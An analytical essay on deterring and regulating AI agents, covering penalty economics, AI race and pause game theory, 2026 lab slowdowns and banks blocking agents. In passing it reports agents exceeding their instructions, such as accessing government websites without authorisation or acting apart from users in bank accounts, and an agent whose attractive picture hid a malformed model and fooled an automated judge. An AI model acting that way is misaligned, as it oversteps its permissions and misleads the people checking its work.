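Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that again none met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Epoch scores models by how many of a task's requirements they meet, and the 35% that the best models missed in October may include the hardest part of the job. The tasks are also few and come from a single employer. Still, the result is consistent with the Remote Labor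 Index, on which the best agent fails more than half of the projects.

Agents can still be useful to a company. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Other companies will probably also hand work to agents one task at a time.

At current failure rates, checking an agent's work pays for itself. If the agent gets a share q of its tasks right, a check that costs C is worth making when C is less than (1 − q)L, where L is what the company loses when bad work slips through. With C at $50 and q at 41.3%, the company should check whenever a mistake would cost it more than about $85, even if no law requires it. If q rises to 95%, the check is worth making only when a mistake would cost more than $1,000. Better agents therefore increase the gain from breaking a rule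 that requires human approval. L also leaves out losses to other people, such as the year's salary an applicant may lose if the assistant wrongly rejects them.

A company might hope to save the labour of checking an agent's work by having another AI do it. The Center for AI Safety tried this with an automated judge, which it calibrated on older models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its actual 3D model was malformed. An evaluator could discover this only by opening the 3D model in the right software, which is the kind of work agents do badly. A law that accepted a second agent as the reviewer would let much of the bad work through.

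### When a violation stops paying

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of deterrence in a 1968 article, *Crime and Punishment*. He treated a crime as a risky venture that people enter if they expect to come out ahead. In the simplest version, G is the gain from a violation, over and above what the violator could have earned lawfully. The chance that the authorities catch and punish the violator is p, and F is the penalty in money. A violator who keeps the gain even when caught can expect G − pF on average, so the violation is unprofitable when

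p × F > G.

The penalty F therefore has to exceed G/p, the gain divided by the chance of being caught. If the authorities catch one violator in twenty, the penalty must be more than twenty times the gain. Confiscating the gain as well lowers that threshold only slightly. The violator then keeps G only by escaping, so the expected result is (1 − p)G − pF, and the penalty must still be more than nineteen times the gain. Becker pointed out that catching people costs the state money while raising a fine costs it little, which makes it tempting to write large fines into law and hire few inspectors.

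The same calculation applies to an employee who uses an agent that her employer forbids. If the agent saves her five hours a week for 48 weeks a year, and she values each hour at $30, she gains $7,200 a year. If dismissal would cost her $30,000 in lost pay, the employer would have to catch and dismiss about one in four such users every year to cancel out the gain. The employer may not try very hard to catch them, because it also profits when they spend some of the saved time on extra work.

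Becker's inequality omits several things that affect whether a company breaks the law. A bank may cancel its contract with a supplier that does, and customers may leave when they read of the accusation, long before any fine. Criminal liability is hard to express in money, and an executive facing prison can't have the company pay instead. Both make violations less attractive than the inequality implies. But a manager who decides to break a rule may collect a bonus this year, while the fine comes three years later and falls on the shareholders. Many people also obey laws without calculating anything, and those who do calculate seldom know p.

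### A supplier with $50 billion in revenue

Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the AI Kill Switch Act would set penalties of up to $20 million a day. A supplier with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day, or $20 million every three and a half hours.

This comparison shows only scale. The bill doesn't ban autonomous agents, and its penalties are for breaching other duties, such as reporting incidents and building the means to shut a model down. The comparison also uses revenue, not profit. If the supplier keeps 10% of its revenue as profit, it earns $13.7 million a day, and the penalty would exceed that.

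A penalty deters a supplier if the expected penalty exceeds the profit from the banned product alone. Suppose a law applied the same penalty to selling a banned kind of agent, and such agents brought in a tenth of the supplier's revenue, half of it profit. The supplier would then gain $2.5 billion a year, or $6.8 million a day. If the penalty covered every day of the violation, the expected penalty would exceed this gain once the chance of being caught rose above 34%.

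Whether the penalty outweighs the gains would depend largely on when it starts to accrue. If it ran only from the day a regulator sent a formal notice, the supplier could sell the agent until the notice arrived, stop the same day and pay nothing.

The European Union's AI Act instead caps fines for providers of general-purpose AI models at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For this supplier, 3% is $1.5 billion, or 75 days at $20 million a day. That is less than the year's gain of $2.5 billion, so even if detection were certain, a single fine would make the violation unprofitable only if the authorities ended it within about seven months. The power to fine again or restrict sales matters more here than the size of the first fine.

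A fixed daily maximum also burdens smaller companies more. The AI Kill Switch Act would apply to companies with at least $500 million a year in revenue from AI. A company at that threshold takes in $1.4 million a day, so the maximum of $20 million for each day of violation could cost it two weeks' revenue. That could destroy the company, though the largest supplier could tolerate the expense. Basing the maximum on a percentage of turnover avoids this disparity, at least among large companies.

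### A startup with $2 million in the bank

A fine larger than a company's assets deters it no more than a fine equal to them, since either would bankrupt it. In the deterrence condition, F therefore has to be the smaller of the fine and the company's assets. If a startup has $2 million and a 10% chance of being caught, its expected penalty can't exceed $200,000.

The gain has no such limit. Suppose the forbidden agent has a 5% chance of making the company worth $50 million. That chance is worth $2.5 million on average, which is more than everything the startup owns, so no fine it could pay would outweigh the gain, even if detection were certain. If the startup spends $250,000 a month on wages and computing, it will also run out of money in eight months, and a regulator whose investigation takes a year will have nothing to collect. Limited liability normally protects the founders' own savings,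 and people harmed by the agent may get nothing either.

The remaining options are to catch violators sooner or to punish people as well as companies. Some evidence supports the second. In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, Barry and Pollman (2016) consider prison for executives a serious deterrent, whereas a company may simply pay fines as they come up. In some American states, running an unlicensed money-transfer business is a felony, and mobile payment companies there have been less willing to test the limits of the licensing rules. Sanders, Casar and Khanna have proposed prison terms, which would affect founders even when a fine would not.

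### Growing too big to ban

p and F are fixed in Becker's inequality, but a company can lower both by winning the political argument. Barry and Pollman, two law professors, use the term "regulatory entrepreneurship" for a business whose plan depends largely on getting the law changed. The company starts selling where the law is unclear or plainly against it, grows as fast as it can, and calls on its users for support when regulators object. A credible promise not to enforce the existing law helps the company as much as a new statute would, because it reduces p to zero.

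Uber, the ride-hailing company, is their main example. Most cities required taxis to have a special licence, but Uber began operating without one. When Virginia's motor vehicle department ordered it to stop, Uber sent its users the contact details of the official responsible, and hundreds wrote to complain. Uber also hired lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transport secretary had told the department to leave the drivers alone. Uber received a temporary permit some weeks later.

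In 2015, New York Mayor Bill de Blasio wanted to cap Uber's growth. Uber added a button to its app that purported to show the effect of his plan and always displayed a 25-minute wait. City hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days and dropped the plan. Uber was also willing to lose money to gain supporters. It sometimes cut fares so far that it paid part of the passenger's trip, and in Paris it paid its drivers' fines.

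Barry and Pollman think the method works best for a business that can add users cheaply, contacts them often and appeals to rich and poor alike. It works better against local rules than national ones, because local campaigns are cheaper and a company can choose where to fight first. It also works better on politicians than on judges. Napster, which let people share music files, and Aereo, which streamed broadcast television, both had to fight national copyright law in federal court. Napster grew more popular during its lawsuit, but that didn't save it, and both companies went bankrupt.

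There are exceptions. The makers of video recorders won their copyright case in the Supreme Court, and Federal Express got Congress to deregulate air cargo in 1977, a year after it began lobbying hard. But Federal Express was also lucky, for example when a large competitor changed sides.

### Whether agent startups fit the pattern

Agent startups have several of the advantages that Uber had. Their product is software, so each new user costs them little beyond the computing. An agent that handles someone's mail and calendar is in touch with that person all day. A startup can also make it unclear whether the law applies by adding a confirmation button that hardly anyone reads and arguing that its agent isn't autonomous.

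Users of agents, though, have less to lose than Uber's riders did. Without Uber, a New Yorker faced a long wait for a taxi, whereas an office worker whose agent loses its autonomous mode can still use the agent by approving more prompts. Few people will write to a senator about that while agents make so many mistakes that someone has to check their work anyway. They may feel differently once the work no longer needs checking and they have to stay at their desks only to approve prompts.

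The bans that Sanders, Casar and Khanna want would be federal and criminal, which Barry and Pollman consider the worst conditions for this strategy. A moratorium in a single state, such as the one proposed in California, would be more vulnerable to it. Agent startups also usually rent their models from a larger company, which has assets to pay a fine and could cut them off, whereas Uber had no such supplier.

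OpenClaw became hard to ban as it spread in China. Cloud providers, large technology companies and local governments joined in, according to China Briefing, and national policy already favoured AI adoption. Some of the officials who would have to enforce a ban would therefore oppose it. The software is also open-source, so fining one company wouldn't remove the copies people have already installed.

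## Competition between companies and countries, and the record of voluntary pauses

In Becker's calculation, the gain from breaking a rule is fixed, but an AI company's gain depends on what its competitors do. A company that pauses while its rivals continue loses customers and staff to them, and the rivals still build the dangerous agents. Its managers may want everyone to pause and still refuse to go first.

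### Two companies and a race

Suppose companies A and B each decide whether to pause work on more autonomous agents. The figures below are invented and are in billions of dollars a year, with each company's share of the expected damage from unsafe agents already subtracted. A's figure comes first.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 8, 8 | 2, 10 |
| A continues | 10, 2 | 5, 5 |

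Suppose two competitors, A and B, each choose whether to pause or continue AI development. If B pauses, A gets 10 by continuing and 8 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 5 by continuing and 2 by pausing. A therefore does better by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both continue and get 5 each, though they would get 8 each if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Dasdan (2026) argues in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that AI development has the same structure if the real payoffs are ordered this way.

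Nobody has measured the real payoffs, and they may be ordered differently. If racing alone were so dangerous that it was worth 7 instead of 10, each company would rather pause if it trusted the other to pause too. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. Companies in a stag hunt mainly need proof that the others have stopped. In a prisoner's dilemma, proof isn't enough, because each company would cheat even if it knew the other was pausing.

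Anthropic has described its position as something like a stag hunt. In a June 2026 essay on AI that designs its own successors, the company said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. According to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), it also warned that pausing alone would only change who was ahead. The offer committed Anthropic to little, since nobody had a way to verify such a pause.

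The best-known model of an AI race allows for degrees of caution. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman give each of n teams a random skill between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill plus 1 − s, so caution slows it down. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for the enmity between teams. If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each chooses

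s = μ / (n × e),

up to a maximum of 1. With μ at 1, two bitter rivals (e = 1) choose a safety level of 0.5 and so accept a 50% chance of disaster. Five such teams choose 0.2, which raises the risk to 80%. Two teams that mind losing much less (e = 0.4) choose full safety.

The race becomes more dangerous if the teams know one another's skills, because the leader can then be only as cautious as its lead allows. Two bitter rivals are on average a third of a point apart in skill, so the average risk rises from 50% to 67%. Companies that publish their progress but not their precautions could therefore increase the risk.

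These results depend on the strong assumptions that there is one race with one winner, that caution always slows a team down, and that no team can bind itself to a safety level in advance. Those assumptions may fit a race to superintelligence, but they don't fit the market for email assistants, where several companies sell agents at once and a company whose agent deletes customers' mail loses business.

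### What changes when a rule binds everyone

A law can change the payoffs by penalizing whoever continues. An expected penalty of 4 makes pausing the better choice for A whatever B does. If B pauses, A gets 8 by pausing and 6 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 2 by pausing and 1 by continuing.

The penalty needed to enforce a pause depends on how many others obey it. Company A gains 2 by continuing if its rival pauses, and 3 if its rival also continues. An expected penalty of 2.5 would therefore keep a pause going but couldn't start one. A regulator needs the most enforcement at the beginning, when each company doubts that the others will comply, and can manage with less later.

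Companies that deal with each other repeatedly might sustain a pause without a law. If one breach ends the pause for good, honouring it is in a company's interest as long as the company values next period's profit at least 40% as much as this period's. But detection has to be quick. If the company values next period's profit 80% as much as this period's, the pause survives cheating that stays hidden for four periods but not for five. The pause also fails if one breakthrough could give the cheat a permanent lead, because the others could no longer punish it.

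US antitrust law is a further obstacle to a private agreement. Courts usually treat a deal between competitors to limit output as illegal without asking whether the companies had a good reason, and Felstead warns that a joint pause could fall under this rule. In a case about engineers who banned competitive bidding, the Supreme Court refused to accept public safety as a defence. A company that loses such a case can owe three times the damage. The commitments, inspections and penalties that would make a pause credible would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

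Felstead examines a scheme by Alaga and Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then stop work on similar models. The antitrust risk is lower, but not eliminated, if each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor. If Congress required the pause, most of the risk would go away, because companies that obey a statute aren't conspiring.

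### Promises to stop

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter to all AI laboratories. The institute asked them to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, but no laboratory paused. According to Felstead, none could be confident that the others would follow. The letter could not give them that confidence, so its failure is evidence about appeals to companies but provides little evidence about a binding moratorium.

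Several companies then made their own promises. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office quotes Anthropic's 2023 commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safety measures fell behind. In 2025, OpenAI promised to "halt further development", and Meta to "stop development", if a model became too dangerous for the available safeguards.

Later versions made restraint depend more on competitors. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its *Preparedness Framework*, which contains its promise to halt. The clause lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change and judges that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic went further in February 2026, when the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* dropped the general promise to stop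 alone. Anthropic argued that the world could be less safe if careful developers stopped while others went ahead. The new text separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The payoff table would lead us to expect both changes, because a company that pauses alone gets 2 when it could get 5 by continuing.

OpenAI's promise was nearly tested in August 2026. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI had already restricted the model to more secure research systems on 7 August, and it released Astra on 3 September. The safeguards may have been ready by then, but OpenAI wanted to sell the model and also decided when its safeguards were good enough.

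### The 2026 calls for a slowdown

OpenAI's August slowdown was real but narrow. 凤凰网's *AI越强，OpenAI和Anthropic为什么反而想踩刹车？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the company's figures for the week after the restriction. Computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while other models received 17.2% more, which offset about 85% of the cut. These figures imply that total computing power fell by only about 2%.

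Employees had increasingly been pressing for something broader. Staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories signed a July statement that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). In early September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that he might seek a coordinated voluntary pause with rival laboratories, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

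Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the call public in an essay on 12 September. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet, and that companies must slow the improvement of their models. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed, and *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did too. Musk and Hassabis agreed in social media posts, which did not commit their companies to anything. Amodei promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman matched the promise. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya thought the essay was an argument for concentrating power in Anthropic.

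Business went on much as before. Anthropic signed a six-year computing contract worth $13.7 billion on the day of the essay, according to 金融界's *AI巨头：嘴上喊刹车，脚上踩油门* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Nolan's *What AI slowdown?* (2026) reports that ten days later, Anthropic and OpenAI released cheaper versions of their flagship models within hours of each other. Neither fact proves bad faith, since a company can rent computers and sell existing models while it trains new ones more slowly. But long contracts make a pause more expensive. Six weeks of the September contract cost about $260 million, whether or not Anthropic uses the computers.

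OpenAI paused again in late September, when it stopped training its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, for example by accessing government websites without authorisation. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent but, according to OpenAI's head of safety systems, "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). By mid-November OpenAI was selling a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

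On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident had forced the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that more than 100 technical employees were moving from work on capabilities to alignment and related projects. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models.

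A six-week pause in pretraining is a long delay for a company with a short lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei writes that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The delay looks smaller when compared with Anthropic's speed of progress. METR examined Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). At that speed, even with no progress for six weeks, Anthropic would still improve its models about 1.8 times as much over a year as it did the year before.

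So leading developers will accept some delay without a law, at least under intense public scrutiny. But they choose its length and scope themselves, and none has stopped long enough to lose its competitive position. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei himself considers a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable".

Some critics think a company should pause alone anyway. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* argues that the usual objection ignores how governments might react. When Anthropic unveiled its Mythos model, for example, the head of Germany's information security agency called for a national AI safety institute. A pause by a leading company might be a similar shock, but the German official was reacting to a powerful new model, and nobody knows whether governments would react as strongly to a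 pause.

### Lobbying over the rule

Companies that can't coordinate among themselves can ask for a law, but they can also spend money to weaken it. The political fund Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favour strict AI rules. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour such rules. These sums are small for the industry, since $100 million is less than 1% of the computing contract that Anthropic signed on 12 September.

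Much of the lobbying concerns preemption, meaning a federal law that would override state AI laws. States have written most of the American rules so far, and such a law could void a moratorium like the one proposed in California. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year block on state AI laws from a budget bill. Supporters of preemption tried again later that year, and the White House and its allies in Congress relaunched the effort in June 2026.

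Anthropic opposed the 2025 attempt, but its own proposal later drew similar criticism. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates objected that it was weaker than the main bill already in Congress. Anthropic's bill would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic replied that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

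The court requirement is a serious weakness in a rule meant to prevent harm. Before the July hack, OpenAI's staff saw warning signs but didn't think them grave enough to stop a test, so a government lawyer could hardly have proved an imminent catastrophe from the same evidence. The requirement also seems at odds with the request Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, made in September for a law that could block models that prove unsafe.

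In his November essay, quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei says federal law should mainly set a minimum standard that states could exceed in most areas. He also rejects the idea that compliance should protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz agrees on both points but doubts Anthropic's broader strategy of setting an example as a leading developer, because it also encourages everyone else to race.

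### The case for and against a moratorium

Under a binding moratorium, no company would have to pause before its rivals, but critics doubt that a government could or should impose one. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, written in response to the 2023 letter, argues that a pause would delay benefits such as better medical diagnosis and wider access to legal services. No federal or state agency had clear authority to order a halt, and companies could argue that the constitutional right to free speech protects training a model on lawfully obtained data. After six months, there would be a debate over whether to extend the moratorium, and companies couldn't plan their hiring or research in the meantime.

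Brookings also considers a moratorium nearly impossible to enforce without whistleblowers. Data and computing power are easy to obtain and have many lawful uses, unlike uranium and centrifuges, which are scarce and have few uses. The government would have to rely on companies to certify their own compliance, and it would not have a full list of the companies that should do so.

Computing power is a better target now than that comparison suggests. 金融界, citing The Information, puts Anthropic's computing commitments over eleven months at $517 billion and at least 14.8 gigawatts, the output of more than a dozen large nuclear reactors. Purchases on that scale would be hard to hide. But an inspector would still have to find out what the machines were doing, and the Sanders bill's threshold would also cover training runs far smaller than those at the frontier.

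*Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (Grady and Castro, 2023) argues from history that fear of a new technology typically rises, peaks and fades as people get used to it, and that legislators who act near the peak make poor law. Its publisher, the Center for Data Innovation, is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that favours light regulation. The argument is a good reason to check alarming claims before acting on them, but a weaker reason to discount the events of July 2026, which the company responsible has confirmed.

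In support of the ban, Sanders and Casar argue that companies that admit they don't fully understand their systems, and that have repeatedly lost control of them, shouldn't be free to make those systems more powerful. They fear that AI could help someone design a virus that kills tens of millions of people. If that is a real possibility, delaying useful products does little harm by comparison, because a society can make up for lost time but not for a catastrophe. They also see the flaws in voluntary pauses as a reason to make a pause compulsory, and present their bill as holding companies to what they have said.

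When they announced the bill, they claimed that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to honour those words. OpenAI's August restrictions already made that an overstatement, but their underlying point holds because no company has given an outsider the power to stop it. The bill also partly answers Brookings, since an act of Congress would supply the missing legal authority and the pause would end when a regulator has rules in place instead of on an arbitrary date. But the pause could become a long one if Congress failed to fund the regulator or the rules took years.

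### If one country stops and another doesn't

Finally, Brookings objects that an American moratorium would not apply abroad, so investment, expertise and jobs would move to other countries. Chinese companies already build models close to the frontier, and local governments in China subsidise agents. If only the United States paused, the same risk might come from other countries instead.

How far this is true depends on what the ban covers. A ban on building agents applies only within the country, but a ban on selling or using them also applies to foreign companies that want customers there. The EU's AI Act covers any company that places an AI system on the European market, wherever the company is based, although the EU has postponed some of the Act's deadlines. Access to hundreds of millions of customers gives sellers a strong reason to comply. Market access gives a government much less influence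 over a foreign army or a laboratory that keeps its best model for itself.

Rival governments may also want some of the same limits. A government that tightly controls its own society has little to gain from agents that nobody can control, and an agent that spreads across the internet would harm Chinese companies as well as American ones. But governments that share an interest in safety would still be tempted to cheat, as companies are in the payoff table.

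*How to Make an AI Deal With China*, a proposal from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), tries to change the payoffs. Amodei's September essay recommended both restricting China's access to advanced chips and negotiating with it over testing, dangerous uses and a speed limit on AI that improves AI. LawAI argues that these policies conflict if the restrictions are permanent, because better algorithms are China's main hope of catching up with fewer chips. If China agreed to limit AI-assisted research while the United States kept withholding advanced chips, it would be accepting second place for good, which is worse for China than no deal.

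LawAI therefore proposes a trade in which China would agree to ban AI that automates its own development, and the United States would give China access to the world's chips on equal terms. Until they reached a deal, the United States would keep its export controls as leverage. LawAI cites as precedent the Cold War treaties that left the United States and the Soviet Union with roughly equal numbers of nuclear weapons, so that neither had to accept the other's dominance.

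The United States would lose its lead in the exchange, and LawAI expects strong resistance to that. Washington could stop further deliveries if China broke the agreement, but it couldn't take back chips China had already bought, so it would have to release the chips in stages. Violations would also be harder to detect than in Cold War arms control, when satellites could count Soviet missile silos, because a laboratory that secretly lets AI agents improve its next model looks much the same from outside as one that doesn't.

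## Banks and online shops that shut agents out

A bank can ban AI agents from its website without a treaty or statute, because it already decides who may log in. In October 2026 several of the largest North American banks announced such bans. They cover third-party agents, which one company supplies to act for a user inside another company's service, such as an assistant that pays a user's bills through her online bank. A year earlier, Amazon had gone to court to keep a shopping agent out of its store. A bank or shop may earn more by shutting agents out, whereas an AI developer that pauses alone loses money to its rivals.

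### The October blocks

JPMorgan Chase went first, when its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors on 13 October that admitting "just any outside agent" was too risky for the bank and its clients. The bank refuses access to any agent it detects trying to get in with a customer's credentials, according to a spokesperson quoted in the Fortune report *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026). Bank of America announced limits the next day. It wants to settle who is liable for a payment that an AI authorises, and it thinks a person should approve any money leaving an account. Citi doesn't let third-party agents log in or carry out transactions at all, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026). The newsletter writer Beliūnas (2026), in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*, adds Wells Fargo, Morgan Stanley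 and the brokerage Charles Schwab to the list.

The Canadian banks RBC and BMO confirmed on 28 October that they also block AI agents, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Some Canadian banks blocking personal AI agents amid security concerns* (2026). RBC conceded that its ban might disappoint the small portion of clients who use agents.

Customers had handed over their passwords because an agent can do little at a bank without them. Most banks offer, or are moving towards, read-only access, which lets an outside program see an account but not pay a bill or move savings. Budgeting apps such as Quicken have long worked this way, and so does Muse, the personal assistant that Meta launched in September. Customers who want an agent to make payments or transfers have few official ways to allow it, so they give it their own login, which breaks the rules at most banks.

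In *Scoop*, published by Axios on 22 October, Mills (2026) reported that banks were finding unauthorised agents inside customer accounts, and that some agents had contacted call centres or seemed to act independently of their users' instructions. One executive told her that the industry had grave concerns about agents taking steps that could affect customers' finances.

There is good evidence that agents were logging in to customer accounts. JPMorgan and Schwab both describe stopping them, and *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (Dunya News, 2026) cites a person in the industry who said banks typically flag and block transactions by agents using shared passwords. The evidence that agents were disobeying their users is much weaker. *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that it comes from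 anonymous sources and that Reuters could not immediately verify it. Mills also reports that many banks can't tell whether a user is directing an agent's activity, so those banks would struggle to know when an agent has disobeyed its user. JPMorgan's block came nine days before the Axios report, so the report can't have caused it.

Morgan Stanley, which also blocks agents, said it hadn't observed any "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". Schwab's chief executive, Richard Wurster, said he gets a daily report on how many agents the firm has blocked and "it's not many". He thinks this is because people don't yet use agents that way in their financial lives. He may be right, but the count leaves out any agents Schwab failed to detect, so it could also be low because detection is poor.

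### Who pays for an agent's mistake

A customer who gives an agent her bank login could lose the whole amount if it sends $3,000 to the wrong account. If a thief had stolen her password and made the same transfer, a federal rule called Regulation E would usually limit her loss to $50, as long as she told the bank within two business days of learning of the theft. But the rule treats a transfer by someone she gave her login to as authorised, until she tells the bank that this person may no longer use it.

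Banks have since changed their terms to make customers responsible for what their agents do. Under Wells Fargo's new agreement, which took effect on 24 November, an agent's instructions "are deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Wells Fargo's New Rule*). Citi went further by making customers responsible even if someone hacks the agent and their login details leak, according to a Korean news report (송, 2026, *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*). PNC and Citizens also changed their terms, according to the same report.

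Citi's contract probably goes further than the law allows. The statute behind Regulation E forbids agreements that waive a customer's rights under it, and a customer whose login is stolen from an agent did not give it to the thief. Regulation E is also written for people and organisations, which includes a company that runs an agent on its own servers. But if the customer runs a free program such as OpenClaw on her own laptop, no one else is operating the agent, and a court might conclude that she made the transfer herself. Lawyers expect litigation over such points, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*. California is already examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting these losses to customers, as PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported in December.

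These terms could discourage customers from using agents even where the bank can't detect them, because the dispute begins only after money has gone missing. But the deterrent is small if accidents are rare. Albu cites a warning by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, that assistants could sweep household cash into accounts paying 3.3% to 5%, while the average US checking account pays 0.1%. A customer with $10,000 in an average checking account would gain $390 a year by letting an agent move it to an account paying 4%. If one agent in a hundred loses its owner $3,000 in a year, her expected loss is $30. She could avoid this risk by moving the money herself, but many people never get round to it, which is why an agent appeals to them.

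### Telling an agent from its owner

An agent that logs in with a customer's username and password looks the same to the bank as the customer logging in. The bank has to rely on indirect signs, such as how a visitor moves through the site. People's habits also vary widely, so any detector will miss some agents and stop some customers. Wrongly stopping even a small share of customers does a lot of damage, because customers far outnumber agents.

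A hypothetical bank gets 10 million logins a day. Agents make 0.1% of them, or 10,000. The bank's detector catches 95% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of people, so it flags 9,500 agent logins and 99,900 of the 9,990,000 human ones. About 9% of the 109,400 flags are correct. If the bank locked every flagged account, it would lock out more than ten customers for each agent, and 500 agents would still get in.

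The result changes a good deal with the assumptions. Each of the other rows below alters one figure in the example.

| Situation | Agents flagged | People flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 9,500 | 99,900 | 9% |
| Detector wrongly flags 0.1% of people | 9,500 | 9,990 | 49% |
| Agents make 5% of logins | 475,000 | 95,000 | 83% |
| 80% of agents identify themselves and the bank sets them aside | 1,900 | 99,900 | 2% |

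Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the last few agents. Catching every agent would add only 500 correct flags, while cutting false alarms by 90% would remove almost 90,000 wrong ones. Flags become more reliable as agents become more common, but by then the bank is turning away hundreds of thousands of logins a day that its customers wanted, which makes the ban more unpopular.

Because most flags are wrong, a bank will usually respond to one with an extra check, such as asking the customer to approve the login on their phone. If that takes 20 seconds, the false alarms in the original example would take up about 555 hours of customers' time a day. Some customers would face far more checks than others. Someone who uses a screen reader, for example, may trigger the detector at every login. The approval also shows only that the customer agrees to the login. That is very useful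 against thieves, but it means the bank is requiring human approval rather than banning agents.

Detecting an agent also doesn't show whether the customer authorised it, which is what a bank most wants to know. One executive told Mills that their bank struggles to distinguish one agent from another, and to tell an authorised agent from one that has got into the account without permission. Authorised and unauthorised agents may use the same software and password.

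### Amazon against Perplexity

When a platform fails to keep an agent out by technical means, it can ask a court to order the agent's supplier to stop. Amazon tried this against Perplexity, the AI search company, whose web browser Comet contains an agent that can compare products and place orders through the user's own Amazon account. Amazon refused the agent access to its store and told Perplexity to stop, complaining that the agent did not identify itself and kept returning after Amazon had tried to block it. Perplexity answered that the agent needs no further permission from Amazon because it acts for the customer, who is entitled to use her own account.

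Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, relying mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, which forbids accessing a computer "without authorization". To win, Amazon had to show that Perplexity was accessing Amazon's computers and that the customer's permission was not enough.

In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains a defendant until the trial. She found that Amazon was likely to win because Comet entered password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. One precedent was a 2016 ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, against Power Ventures, a company that collected people's social media accounts in one place. Facebook users had given Power permission to use their accounts, but the court held that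 Power broke the law by continuing after Facebook told it to stay out.

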